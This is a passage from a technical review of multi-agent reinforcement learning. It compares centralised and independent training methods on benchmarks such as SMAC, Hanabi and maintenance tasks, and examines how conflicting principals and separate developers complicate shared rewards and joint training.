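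In 2020, QMIX was among the strongest methods on SMAC, and independent Q-learning was far behind. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues ran IPPO on 16 maps at the highest difficulty setting and found that it beat QMIX on three of the hardest. They also compared it with published results for an early version of MAPPO. On the map called "corridor", IPPO won 80% of battles and MAPPO won none. With six hydralisks against eight zealots, IPPO won 60% and MAPPO 9%. When they gave their own critics the full state, performance became much worse on several hard maps, so central information seemed to be harmful.

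A year later, Yu and colleagues got 98% to 100% on corridor with MAPPO, depending on the critic's input. The earlier failure therefore came from that version of the method, not from centralised critics in general. Across 23 maps, with six runs per method, MAPPO and IPPO performed nearly equally. With the best critic input, MAPPO's median win rate was within four percentage points of IPPO's on 22 of the maps. The exception was the largest battle, 27 marines against 30, where MAPPO won 94% and IPPO 70%.

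*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues, 2021) compares such results with those for older methods. The table shows median win rates (%) on six of the paper's 14 maps.

| Battle | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX | COMA | Independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 100 | 100 | 95 | 43 | 75 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 89 | 87 | 75 | 1 | 49 |
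| 27 marines against 30 | 94 | 69 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88 | 84 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 84 | 83 | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 100 | 98 | 84 | 0 | 0 |

MAPPO, QMIX and COMA all use centralised training, but COMA did worse than independent Q-learning on eight of the 14 maps and better on only one. IPPO and independent Q-learning both use local values, yet IPPO won nearly every battle on the corridor map and independent Q-learning won none. The figures come from different papers, so training conditions may differ. Still, gaps this large suggest that the learning algorithm matters more here than whether the critic is central.

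SMAC may also make central information look less useful than it is. Ellis and colleagues introduced a successor, SMACv2, in 2022 after finding that units in the original battles barely had to react to what they observed. If agents can win with a nearly fixed routine, giving the critic information about hidden enemies adds little.

Zawalski and colleagues' own method, MA-Trace, did benefit from centralisation. It is an actor-critic method that corrects for slightly outdated data, so that many machines can collect experience at once. When they replaced its centralised critic with one per agent that used only that agent's observations, the method was less stable and typically got weaker results. But more central information was not always better. A critic that received all the agents' observations did slightly better than one that received the full game state, although the state includes enemies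 that no agent can see. On two of the harder maps, the state-based version learned much more slowly and often failed.

IPPO's agents shared their networks in both the 2020 and the 2021 StarCraft experiments, and this sharing may be a large advantage. When Zawalski and colleagues gave each MA-Trace agent its own actor network, results became considerably worse except on some of the easiest maps. On SMAC, separate networks might therefore hurt performance more than removing central information from the critic.

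### Beyond StarCraft

Yu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for centralised critics in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have to work out which cards to play from limited hints and each other's moves. Unlike IPPO's critic, MAPPO's also received the agent's own cards. The table gives average scores out of 25 after up to 10 billion training steps, with at least three runs per method.

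| Players | MAPPO | IPPO | VDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | 23.83 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | 23.71 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | 23.03 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | 21.28 |

With two players, the extra information made no difference, but with five it raised the score by 2.3 points. VDN, which trains the agents' value functions together but gives them no extra information, also beat IPPO with three or more players.

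In a set of simulated football tasks, each agent observed the whole state, so MAPPO and IPPO were the same method. This method scored in 88% of attempts with three attackers against one defender, while QMIX scored in 8%. In a difficult counter-attack, the rates were 77% and 3%. QMIX's centralised training did not offset whatever advantage PPO had.

On the speaker and listener task, much of MADDPG's original advantage over independent DDPG seems to reflect DDPG's weakness as an independent learner. In the MADDPG paper, independent DDPG agents reached the right landmark far less often than MADDPG agents. Yu and colleagues later tested PPO-based methods on the task, giving the speaker and listener separate networks because their observations and actions differ. MAPPO did better than MADDPG, and IPPO finished only slightly below MAPPO. A broad earlier benchmark that Yu and colleagues cite is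 consistent with this, since PPO-based methods were often competitive in it, while COMA was clearly behind MADDPG and QMIX.

### The price of decentralization

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* measures how far learning methods fall short of the best possible result, which comparing them only with each other does not show. It uses maintenance problems small enough for a planning program to find a nearly optimal central policy.

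The system has four components that wear out at different rates, and each is managed by one agent. At every step, an agent can do nothing, inspect its component or repair it. Inspections cost 3 to 8, repairs cost 30 to 90, and sending out a maintenance crew adds a fixed charge of 4. The team also pays 750 multiplied by the probability that the whole system fails. Each agent knows only the estimated condition of its own component. The experimenters varied k, the number of components that must work for the system to work. All four must work when k = 4, and any one is enough when k = 1.

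The "price" is the extra cost of the agents' policies as a percentage of the central planner's cost. The next table gives it for the best of ten training runs per method. IACC is a basic actor-critic method with a centralised critic, and IAC is the same method with local critics.

| Components needed | IACC | MAPPO | QMIX | VDN | IAC | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
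| 3 of 4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 2 of 4 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 1 of 4 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 12.5 | 15.4 | 14.9 | 8.6 |

The negative value arises because the costs are estimates from simulation. Agents share networks in all six methods, including the two independent ones, IAC and IPPO. The mean loss rose from 0.3% when all components were necessary to 10.3% when one was enough. Both averages include a method whose agents act on everyone's information. Even the worst learned policy cost much less than the best simple maintenance rule, which cost 39% more than the optimum in the hardest case.

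Central training does not consistently do better in the table. IPPO did better than MAPPO when two components were enough and slightly worse when one was. QMIX and VDN, both CTDE methods, were among the worst in the last row. Central information helped most when IACC was compared with IAC, cutting the loss from 14.9% to 6.3%. Both of these methods train on old experience from a replay memory.

Redundancy causes trouble because the value of a repair depends on what the other agents do. Suppose two components have failed and one working component would be enough. Repairs cost 1 and 2, and system failure costs 10. The reward is −10 if neither agent acts, −1 or −2 if only the first or second agent repairs its component, and −3 if both do. VDN has to give each repair a value that doesn't depend on the partner's action. Averaged over the partner's two actions, repairing is better by 4 for the first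 agent and by 3 for the second. Both therefore repair, and the team gets −3 when it could have got −1 by repairing only the first component. Repairing both would be correct if the system needed both components.

The study also separates the effect of limited information from the effect of choosing actions separately. When one component was enough, single controllers that chose all four actions together came within about 1% of the optimum. Another method gave every agent all the information, even during execution, but had each choose its own action. It lost 6.8%, slightly more than IACC, whose agents acted on local information. Full information was evidently not enough for the agents to coordinate their repairs.

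IACC's best policy settled this with a fixed schedule. The agents for the two components that are cheapest to repair each made a repair every five steps, starting at steps 7 and 4, while the other two agents let their components fail. The agents could not observe the time, but without inspections, a component's estimated condition changes predictably after each repair, so an agent can use it to time the next one.

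### Teaching local agents with a central policy

Even if joint choice is what matters, training a central controller first and then teaching the local agents to imitate it can fail. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) shows why with a small example. Three agents each name a number, and the team succeeds if the numbers add up to 10. If all three say 3 and then adjust at the same time, they may all switch to 4, which takes the total from 9 to 12.

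A controller that chooses for the agents in sequence avoids this problem. It might pick 3 or 4 at random for the first agent, 3 for the second, and whatever brings the total to 10 for the third. But local agents that imitate this controller cannot see each other's choices. The first and third both learn to choose 3 or 4 with equal probability, so the total is 10 in only half of the attempts. A controller that always chose 4, 3 and 3 would be just as successful, and it would be easy to imitate.

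Li and colleagues' method, MAGPO, uses a central controller that picks the agents' actions in sequence, and keeps it close to policies that local agents can carry out. In each round, the controller collects experience and improves its policy. The local agents then match the improved policy as closely as they can, and the controller resets to match them before the next round. Li and colleagues prove that no round lowers the team's return when the agents see the full state and the updates are exact, but the proof doesn't cover real tasks with partial observability. In tests on 43 tasks in six environments, they report that MAGPO consistently beat strong CTDE methods and matched or beat fully centralised ones.

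Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CADP*, let agents exchange advice during training instead. Each agent learns how much weight to give messages based on the others' observations. Once the team performs well, a penalty gradually shifts all the weight to the agent's own message, until it no longer needs the others. Adding this to QMIX raised its win rate from 43% to 68% with 5 marines against 6, and from 70% to 84% on corridor. Adding it to MAPPO raised the win rates from 85% to 97% and from 96% to 98%.

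The largest gains came in the battle of 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots, where QMIX rose from 24% to 93% and MAPPO from 35% to 90%. But Yu and colleagues had already reached 83% with ordinary QMIX and 84% with ordinary MAPPO, so part of the improvement may come from weak baselines. Advice also helped in football, where every agent already saw the whole state. Central training can therefore help agents even when it gives them no new information about the environment, presumably because exchanging advice helps them coordinate their exploration.

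A third method moves agents from central to local control one at a time. *CtoD-MAT* (Takayama and Fujita, 2026) starts with a team that acts in sequence, each agent taking account of those before it, and gradually lets more agents act alone. The first agent in a sequence already acts on its own observation alone, so agents can use much of the same network whether they act in sequence or independently. On four hard StarCraft maps, the final local policies matched or beat MAPPO. With six hydralisks against eight zealots, they won 98% of battles, compared with 88% for MAPPO.

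None of the results described here for these three methods includes IPPO. They are evidence that there are more effective ways to use central training than a centralised critic, but they do not show how much a similar effort would improve independent learners.

### Independent learners with private models

Niedziółka-Domański put such effort into an independent learner, using the private models described in the section on independent learning. With three agents covering landmarks, this method earned more reward than MADDPG by the end of training. With four and eight agents, the two methods earned roughly the same, although it was not clear that either had finished learning with eight.

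These agents exchanged nothing during training, so this is a stricter test than most IPPO results. But it covers only one task, which was fully observed, so MADDPG, an older CTDE method, had little hidden information to exploit. An early test with a limited field of view did not include a comparison method.

### When central information pays

The Hanabi results suggest that central information is most useful when facts hidden from an agent strongly affect the value of its actions, and when the agent has to account for the behaviour of several partners. In two-player Hanabi, the agent's own observations were enough to train a good critic. In football, where nothing was hidden, a centralised critic had no extra information to use. Hidden information that rarely affects the agent's best action can even harm learning, as in the target-catching task, where it mostly added noise.

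In other tasks, such as redundant components, the climbing game and choosing numbers that must add up to 10, a good solution depends on how the agents divide up roles. A central controller finds these solutions easily, but a centralised critic often does not, because each actor still updates as if it were choosing alone. For these tasks, central training is more promising when it coordinates the agents' choices while they learn, as MAGPO does.

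The benefit also depends on the learning algorithm. Centralised training made a large difference to methods that learn from old experience, such as Q-learning and IAC. PPO trains on recent data, and its independent version usually performed similarly to the centralised one. A developer who already uses PPO therefore has less to gain from a centralised critic than the early comparisons implied.

There is much less evidence about agents from different developers. In the IPPO results on StarCraft and the maintenance systems, the agents shared networks. Agents had separate networks in the speaker and listener task, where IPPO came close to MAPPO, and in the landmark task with private models. In both of these tasks, one research team still ran all the agents.

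## Different principals and the missing shared reward

In the comparisons so far, one developer trained every agent towards one goal. Personal assistants, by contrast, are now trained by different companies and serve different users. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send emails and make purchases for individual ChatGPT users, and they compete with Meta's Muse (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Either assistant can use its owner's email, logins and calendar (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026). The table sorts such cases by who trained the agents and whom they serve.

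| | Same principal | Different principals |
|---|---|---|
| **Same developer** | One maker's robots moving stock around one company's warehouse | Two people arranging a sale, each through a Dot |
| **Different developers** | One person who lets both a Dot and Muse manage their calendar | A Dots user and a Muse user arranging a sale |

Whether one training program can reach all the agents depends on who develops them, and whether there is one reward to train them on depends on who their principals are. We can isolate the effect of different principals by assuming that one developer still trains all the agents and can observe everything they do.

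### A prisoner's dilemma under three training methods

The company that builds robots for two rival clients could be in this position. Say that both clients' robots use the same loading yard. A robot cooperates if it spends part of its time clearing the only lane, and defects if it just carries its own client's goods. The robots choose once, at the same moment. The clients' rewards are as follows, with client 1's first:

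| | Robot 2 cooperates | Robot 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Robot 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Client 1 is better off if robot 1 defects, whatever robot 2 does. The client gets 5 instead of 3 if robot 2 cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. The same holds for client 2. If each robot serves its own client, both defect and each client gets 1, although each would have had 3 if both robots had cooperated. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, separates two motives for defecting in such games, greed and fear. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, here 5 − 3 = 2. Fear is the loss an agent avoids by not letting a defector exploit it, here 1 − 0 = 1.

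If the developer gives each robot the sum of the two rewards, each gets 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one does and 2 when neither does. Each robot then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so the dilemma disappears.

QMIX has no difficulty with this version. The team value rises whenever either robot switches to cooperation, so it belongs to the monotonic class that QMIX is designed to represent. If each robot gives defection the value 0 and cooperation the value 1, and x is the total, then

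Q_tot = 2 + min(3x, x + 2)

yields 2, 5 and 6 exactly. Each robot picks its higher value and cooperates. Even VDN's cruder sum would do. Its best fit to the four cells is 6.5 for mutual cooperation, 4.5 for each mixed pair and 2.5 for mutual defection, which puts the joint actions in the right order.

Rashid and colleagues designed QMIX for a single shared reward, so the developer had to add the clients' rewards together before running it. If the developer used client 1's reward alone, QMIX would work just as well, but it would teach robot 1 to defect and robot 2 to cooperate, for rewards of 5 and 0 respectively.

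COMA makes it possible to follow a single update. Suppose that each robot currently cooperates half the time. If robot 1 cooperates, its counterfactual advantage (the value of cooperating minus the average over its two actions) is:

| | On the sum of rewards | On client 1's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 2 cooperates | 6 − (6 + 5)/2 = +0.5 | 3 − (3 + 5)/2 = −1 |
| Robot 2 defects | 5 − (5 + 2)/2 = +1.5 | 0 − (0 + 1)/2 = −0.5 |

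Every update makes cooperation more likely when the reward is the sum, and less likely when it is the client's own. The right-hand column requires a modified version of Foerster and colleagues' method, with one critic per client. This version would still calculate precisely how robot 1's action affected the return, and the result would show that cooperating cost client 1 money.

MADDPG already allows separate rewards, but it needs continuous actions, so let each robot choose a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, written x₁ and x₂, with rewards that vary as if these were probabilities. There are no later steps to predict, and a fully trained critic for client 1 is therefore just the reward itself:

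Q₁(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁x₂ + 5(1 − x₁)x₂ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

The actor follows the slope of this function in x₁, which is −(1 + x₂). The slope is always negative, so robot 1 cooperates less and less until it stops. It is steepest, at −2, when robot 2 cooperates fully. For the sum of rewards, the slope is 3 − 2x₂, which is always positive.

The critic in this example receives both robots' actions and predicts client 1's reward perfectly, and robot 1 defects because of that prediction. A centralised critic can reduce non-stationarity and poor credit assignment, which are problems of missing information, but not a conflict of interest, because defection remains the better choice for each client even with full information.

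*Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis et al., 2023) states that imperfectly aligned goals make centralised training "in general unfeasible". Taken literally, this is too strong, because it applies to QMIX and COMA but not to MADDPG.

### How much conflict it takes

The conflict can be much milder than in the loading yard. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two agents that each provide half of a service and choose a quality level from 0 to 7. The quality of the service is the lower of the two levels, and each agent receives that number as its reward. The agent that chose the lower level also gets a bonus of 4, or each agent gets 2 if they chose the same level.

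If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, and its partner gets 6. If the partner also drops to 6, both get 8, and either could get 9 by dropping to 5. The same incentive continues down to 0, the only equilibrium, where each agent gets 2 and neither can gain by changing its choice. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect ordinary learners that care only about their own reward, including Q-learning with random exploration and gradient ascent, to end up at 0. A trainer that maximised the sum of the two rewards would keep both agents at 7, since one agent dropping to 6 lowers the total from 18 to 16.

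Conitzer and Oesterheld present this mainly as a warning about agents that are almost perfectly aligned with one human objective. They point out that it applies equally to two agents that each perfectly serve a different group of people, if the groups' objectives differ slightly. With more quality levels, the difference can be arbitrarily small relative to the stakes.

Matrix games isolate the incentive but leave out most of what makes learning hard. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the reward in nine simulated social dilemmas, where agents move around a grid and see only their surroundings. In Clean Up, for example, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river. In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone, but gold is worth more and takes a group. All agents learned with IPPO, and the experiments varied how much each agent valued the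 others' rewards. The table gives mean returns for six of the nine tasks. "Half" means that an agent valued another agent's reward half as much as its own.

| Task | Own reward only | Half | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 741 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 299 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 260 | 227 |

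A common reward beat purely private rewards in all nine tasks, and in Clean Up private rewards produced nothing. On StarCraft maps, adding central information to IPPO's critic usually changed the win rate by a few percentage points, while in the nine tasks changing only the reward often changed the return severalfold. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and Guo and colleagues chose theirs because private and collective interests conflict in them. But in tasks of this kind, losing the shared reward seems to matter much more than losing the centralised critic.

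Guo and colleagues describe MAPPO's centralised value function as a way to encourage prosocial behaviour. In the loading yard, it would encourage such behaviour only if it predicted the sum of the clients' rewards.

### The jointly trained policy is not an equilibrium

Suppose both clients accept the summed reward, and the developer delivers two robots that cooperate. Each client gets 3. Client 1 can then keep training its robot on client 1's reward alone, while robot 2's policy stays fixed. This is an ordinary single-agent problem, and the solution is to defect, which raises client 1's reward from 3 to 5 and cuts client 2's from 3 to 0. Client 2 can do the same. If both retrain their robots, each client is back to getting 1.

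During training, each robot's reward was the sum of both payoffs, which made mutual cooperation an equilibrium. It is not an equilibrium under the original payoffs, which are the ones the clients face. The developer wouldn't notice anything wrong during training, since the policies converge and the team return reaches its maximum. Decentralised execution makes later deviation easy, because whoever holds one robot's policy can change it without touching the other's.

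Whether deviating benefits an agent depends on the game. Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on the common reward with agents trained on private rewards, and compared their average returns over 30 episodes. In Clean Up, Coop Mining and Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, the agents trained on private rewards did better once enough of the others cooperated. The defector in Clean Up picks apples while the others clean the river, but it needs at least three of them cleaning. As in the loading yard, a principal in these tasks would gain by replacing its jointly trained agent.

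In the other six tasks, an agent did better by cooperating when the others all cooperated, and did better by defecting only if some of them already had. Joint training might therefore last longer in these tasks if every principal trusted the others. A single defector could still do great damage. In Harvest: Open, apples grow back only near other apples, so a defector that picks the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for everybody.

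This result may be too optimistic about the six tasks. The defectors had learned among other defectors, so they had never practised exploiting a cooperative group. A principal that retrained its agent against the delivered cooperators might get one that takes more than its share of apples but leaves each patch alive. The experiment included no such agents.

### Choosing the weights is bargaining

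Adding the rewards is a choice to weight each client by one half. With a weight of w for client 1 and 1 − w for client 2, mutual cooperation in the loading yard is worth 3, robot 1 exploiting robot 2 is worth 5w, and robot 2 exploiting robot 1 is worth 5(1 − w). Mutual cooperation is therefore the best joint action only if w is between 0.4 and 0.6. At w = 0.7, a perfectly trained team has robot 1 defect and robot 2 cooperate. No algorithm can determine which weight is right, because every weight leads to an outcome where improving one client's reward would reduce the other's.

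The clients in the yard might quickly agree on equal weights, because their positions are the same. Agreement is harder in an asymmetric game from Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Bach is worth 4 to the first player and 1 to the second. Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. Nobody gains by betraying the other here. The only question is which concert, and three reasonable rules give three different answers:

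| Rule: maximise | Choice | Average rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the two rewards | Bach | 4 and 1 |
| The smaller of the two rewards | Stravinsky | 2 and 2 |
| The product of the two rewards | A coin toss that both players see | 3 and 1.5 |

The weighted sum of the two players' rewards is highest for Bach if the first player's weight is above 1/3, and for Stravinsky if it is below. The coin toss is never the only best option, because at exactly 1/3 every option ties. Choosing a weight is therefore the same as choosing the concert, so players who want different concerts will also disagree about the weight.

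The result of weighting both players equally also depends on the units of reward. If the second player's developer had recorded the same preferences on a scale three times as large, Stravinsky would have the higher total, with 2 + 6 = 8 against 4 + 3 = 7 for Bach. Reinforcement learning gives no reason to prefer either scale, since multiplying one agent's rewards by 3 does not change which policy is best for that agent.

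The product avoids this problem, because rescaling either reward doesn't change the choice. Clifton includes it, under the name of Nash welfare, among the functions that parties could agree to maximise jointly. The full version multiplies together the parties' gains over their "disagreement points", which are what each would get without a deal. Clifton suggests setting this point to the return that a party can guarantee itself, or the return it would expect if the agents learned independently. A party that can do well alone therefore has a claim to more.

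Some games leave less room for dispute. Stastny and colleagues describe one with two possible agreements. The first gives the players 15 and 10, and the second gives them 1 and 11. The second player slightly prefers the second agreement, but no impartial rule would choose it. A weighted sum of the payoffs favours the first agreement whenever the first player has more than 1/15 of the total weight. A developer that trained both agents on the unweighted sum would probably face few complaints.

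The parties also have to agree on a rule. Suppose each principal trains its own concert-goer to be fair, one by maximising the sum of the two rewards and the other by maximising the smaller reward. The first agent always chooses Bach and the second always chooses Stravinsky, so both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. A joint training run has the advantage of preventing it by imposing one rule on both agents, but somebody has to choose that rule first.

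### Rewards that principals can misstate

A developer that adds up rewards has to know what they are. This is easy for a shared reward, since the owner of the whole team has no reason to lie about its own goal, but separate principals do have a reason to lie about theirs.

In the loading yard, suppose client 1 says it values being the only defector at 7, when the true figure is 5. The sum for that outcome becomes 7 + 0, which is more than the 6 for mutual cooperation, so the developer trains robot 1 to defect and robot 2 to cooperate. Client 1 actually gets 5 instead of 3, and client 2 gets 0. If client 2 exaggerates in the same way, the two one-sided outcomes tie at 7. A developer that picks between them at random gives each client 2.5 on average, less than the 3 each would get if both told the truth.

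Putting every player's rewards on the same scale does not solve this, because a player can still lie about how much it values one outcome relative to another. If the rewards in the concert example are rescaled so that each player's favourite counts as 1, Bach and Stravinsky both total 1.5. If the second player then claims that Bach is worthless to it, Bach's total falls to 1 while Stravinsky's stays at 1.5.

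Clifton treats this as a general obstacle to agreement. Parties often have private information about their costs and strengths, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Political scientists consider this one of the main reasons rational states go to war. Research on training cooperative agents mostly assumes this problem doesn't arise. Stastny and colleagues, for example, let each player know the other's rewards in full because the algorithms they tested require it.

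The problem is more serious when the developer cannot check what a client values. If a client's reward is the number of parcels delivered, the simulator can count them. But a log does not record how much the client would pay for one more parcel, or how it weighs speed against damage, and the developer needs this information to weight the clients' rewards in a shared sum. A centralised critic does not help, because it learns to predict whatever reward the training program gives it.

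### Building cooperative agents from the start

This may seem too pessimistic, since developers decide what their agents want. *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, raises this objection by asking why developers don't just design agents to be friendly and altruistic. Agents don't have to behave like the selfish players of game theory.

Training such agents is technically possible. Guo and colleagues tested a method called social value orientation, which gives agent i the reward

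Uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ* − θ|, with θ = arctan(average reward of the others / rᵢ)

The angle θ is 0° if only the agent gets reward, 45° if it and the others do equally well, and 90° if only the others get reward. The designer chooses a target θ*, and the agent receives a penalty, weighted by w, for missing it. In Clean Up, the return was 0.02 with a target of 0°, about 51 with 45° and about 1,411 with 90°. Returns were highest with the 90° target in all nine tasks. The agents learned to benefit one another without a common reward.

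The foundation replies that developers have financial reasons to build something else. In *Cooperative Agents*, another part of the course, it asks readers whether they would pick an assistant that always puts the common good first or one that does what is best for them. It expects most people and companies to want an assistant that negotiates good deals and protects their interests. This is a guess without survey evidence, but the loading yard example shows why it is plausible. If a fraction q of the robots in the yard cooperate, a cooperative robot earns its owner 3q on average and a defecting one earns 5q + (1 − q). The defector always earns more, by 1 + q, and its lead grows as more of the other robots cooperate. A company that sells defectors can therefore promise each customer more, even though customers as a group do worst when everyone buys them.

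The foundation acknowledges that the language models it considered were very accommodating and not very strategic, and that social dilemmas between them had not yet caused noticeable harm. It expects this to change as developers make agents harder to exploit. Such agents could still cooperate with those that cooperate in return while protecting themselves from the rest, and if the same agents meet repeatedly, this may even benefit an agent's owner more than always defecting. In a single encounter with a stranger, however, an agent has no past behaviour from which to judge whether the other will cooperate.

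The objection is strongest when one developer supplies everybody. If one company makes all the robots in the yard, the company can make them all cooperative, and no customer's robot meets a defector. This lasts as long as customers cannot retrain their robots or buy from a rival.

Good intentions don't solve the concert problem either. Two altruistic agents can disagree about what is best for everyone, with one favouring the larger total and the other the more equal split. They would then fail to meet for the same reason as before. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, a bargaining problem has no single action that is obviously "cooperative", so somebody has to define the term.

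### When a shared reward is still possible

The simplest case is a single owner. If the two clients merge, the new company receives both rewards, so retraining either robot to exploit the other would lower its total from 6 to 5. The summed reward then accurately represents the principal's interests and satisfies everything QMIX and COMA assume about the reward. The owner may still care more about one depot than another, but it can weight the depots accordingly without negotiating with anyone.

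Separate principals need a binding agreement, either to share the proceeds or about how their agents will behave.

Sharing rewards changes the game itself. Suppose each client keeps a fraction s of its reward and gives the rest to the other. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) studies the general version, in which each of n agents divides what it gives up equally among the others, and explains that everyone maximises the team's total when s = 1/n. But full pooling is often unnecessary. In the loading yard, mutual cooperation still gives each client 3, while a lone defector keeps 5s and gives the other client 5(1 − s). If the other client cooperates, a client does at least as well by cooperating when s is at most 0.6. If the other defects, cooperating brings in 5(1 − s) instead of 1, so s can be as high as 0.8. The clients can therefore each keep 60% of their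 own reward without either gaining by defecting.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) defines this largest safe fraction as a game's self-interest level. The paper's prisoner's dilemma has different payoffs, and its self-interest level is 3/4. In Guo and colleagues' tasks, the amount of sharing needed varied widely. In Coop Mining, agents that valued others' rewards only a quarter as much as their own did about as well as agents with a common reward. Gift Refinement needed a fully common reward. In Clean Up, agents did best when they valued others' rewards half as much as their own, and did much worse with a common reward. Guo and colleagues think the private part of the reward made it easier for agents to learn which of their own actions had helped.

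Sharing rewards removes the incentive to retrain only if the clients actually transfer money to each other. If a developer mixes the rewards only inside its training program, each client's income stays the same, and each is still tempted to retrain. If the clients do transfer the money, they no longer need to monitor each other's robots, but they need to check each other's accounts, because a client that hides part of its income can hand over less.

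The sharing also has to be binding. Kölle and colleagues trained two agents separately on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When a fixed rule split all rewards equally, both agents learned to cooperate. When each agent could choose at every step whether to share, and rewards were split only if both agreed, both learned to defect and not to share. They learned to cooperate, though slowly, when they could trade lasting shares in each other's rewards. This probably worked because a trade stayed in force until both agents agreed to reverse it, so neither could take its share back on its own when defecting looked attractive.

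The second form leaves the rewards unchanged and commits the agents to particular actions. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), agents first propose a joint action, and the proposal binds them only if every agent commits to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent risks nothing by committing, because the commitment lapses if its partner refuses. The agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and to commit to it with a probability approaching 1. Agents trained with IPPO, without such a mechanism, ended in mutual defection after a few iterations.

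In that experiment, the environment enforced every commitment automatically. The two clients would instead need a contract that forbids them to change the robots after delivery, and a way to detect violations. Clifton's outline of such an agreement therefore includes a rule for detecting and punishing deviations, in addition to the welfare function and the policies that maximise it. With these safeguards in place, the clients can treat the agreed sum as a shared reward and train their robots on it together, as long as one developer has access to both.

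## Different developers and the missing joint training run

Suppose two companies with the same interests build robots for one rescue service, and all the robots earn the same reward for each survivor the team brings out. This gives QMIX and COMA the shared reward they need, but they also need data from every robot, and each company has data only from its own robots.

### What a joint run needs from each developer

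| Requirement | Methods that need it | Why a developer might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's observations, or the full state | MADDPG, COMA, QMIX, MAPPO | Logs can contain users' emails or camera footage |
| Every agent's actions | MADDPG, COMA, QMIX | Combined with observations, they let a rival copy the agent |
| Rewards | All; QMIX, COMA and MAPPO need a single team reward | The reward function may be private or proprietary |
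| A common simulator | All, unless the agents train together in the field | It exposes how each company's hardware behaves |
| Access to each agent's network | VDN and QMIX; MADDPG needs the policies unless it infers them | The network is the product |
| A common update schedule | COMA, MAPPO, HAPPO | Each company wants to release updates when it chooses |
| Shared parameters | Usual in COMA and MAPPO, but optional | The companies would depend on one network |

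A single entry in QMIX's replay memory contains data from both companies. For agents that see the full state, Rashid and colleagues list its contents as the state, the joint action, the reward, the next state and whether the episode has ended. Neither company could write such an entry from its own logs. Pooling the logs would solve this, but a competitor could then use them to copy a robot, the way MADDPG infers other agents' policies.

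The rescue service sets the reward, but a company may add terms that it does not want to share, such as a penalty for wear on the motors. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) considers agents that keep learning while they interact, such as self-driving cars from competing companies, and gives three reasons against making rewards public. Designers may want to change a reward function without affecting the rest of the system. The function may be proprietary, or built from individual users' data that designers cannot share for privacy reasons. And the human drivers on the same road have no reward signal to publish.

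Secret rewards hinder MADDPG less than QMIX, because each MADDPG agent has its own critic. A company could train its critic on the pooled observations and actions while keeping its reward to itself. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a cooperative setting in which the group tries to maximise its average reward, though individual rewards may be confidential. When they are, the agents have to communicate in some other way.

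Companies could also keep their networks private. With QMIX, each company could run its own network, send the mixing network the values of its robot's chosen action and best next action, and apply the correction that comes back. Federated reinforcement learning protects the data instead. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) describes how each party trains on its own data and sends only parameters or gradients to a server, which combines them and returns the result. This keeps the data private but gives everyone a common model, so it doesn't help a company that wants to protect its network.

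### Ten levers

If the companies share nothing, each can still train a complete team in its own simulator with MAPPO or QMIX. The service then sends out one robot from each company, so each robot works with partners from different training runs. Researchers call this cross-play, as opposed to self-play, in which agents play with the same partners they trained with.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten levers to show what can go wrong. Two players each pull one lever without communicating, and they earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of nine levers gives a reward of 1, and matching on the tenth gives 0.9.

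In each company's simulator, the robots soon agree on a lever that pays 1, so training appears completely successful. They settle on one of the nine such levers by chance. When the service pairs robots from the two companies, they have a one in nine chance of matching and earn about 0.11 on average. If both had learned to pull the lever that pays 0.9, they would earn that every time.

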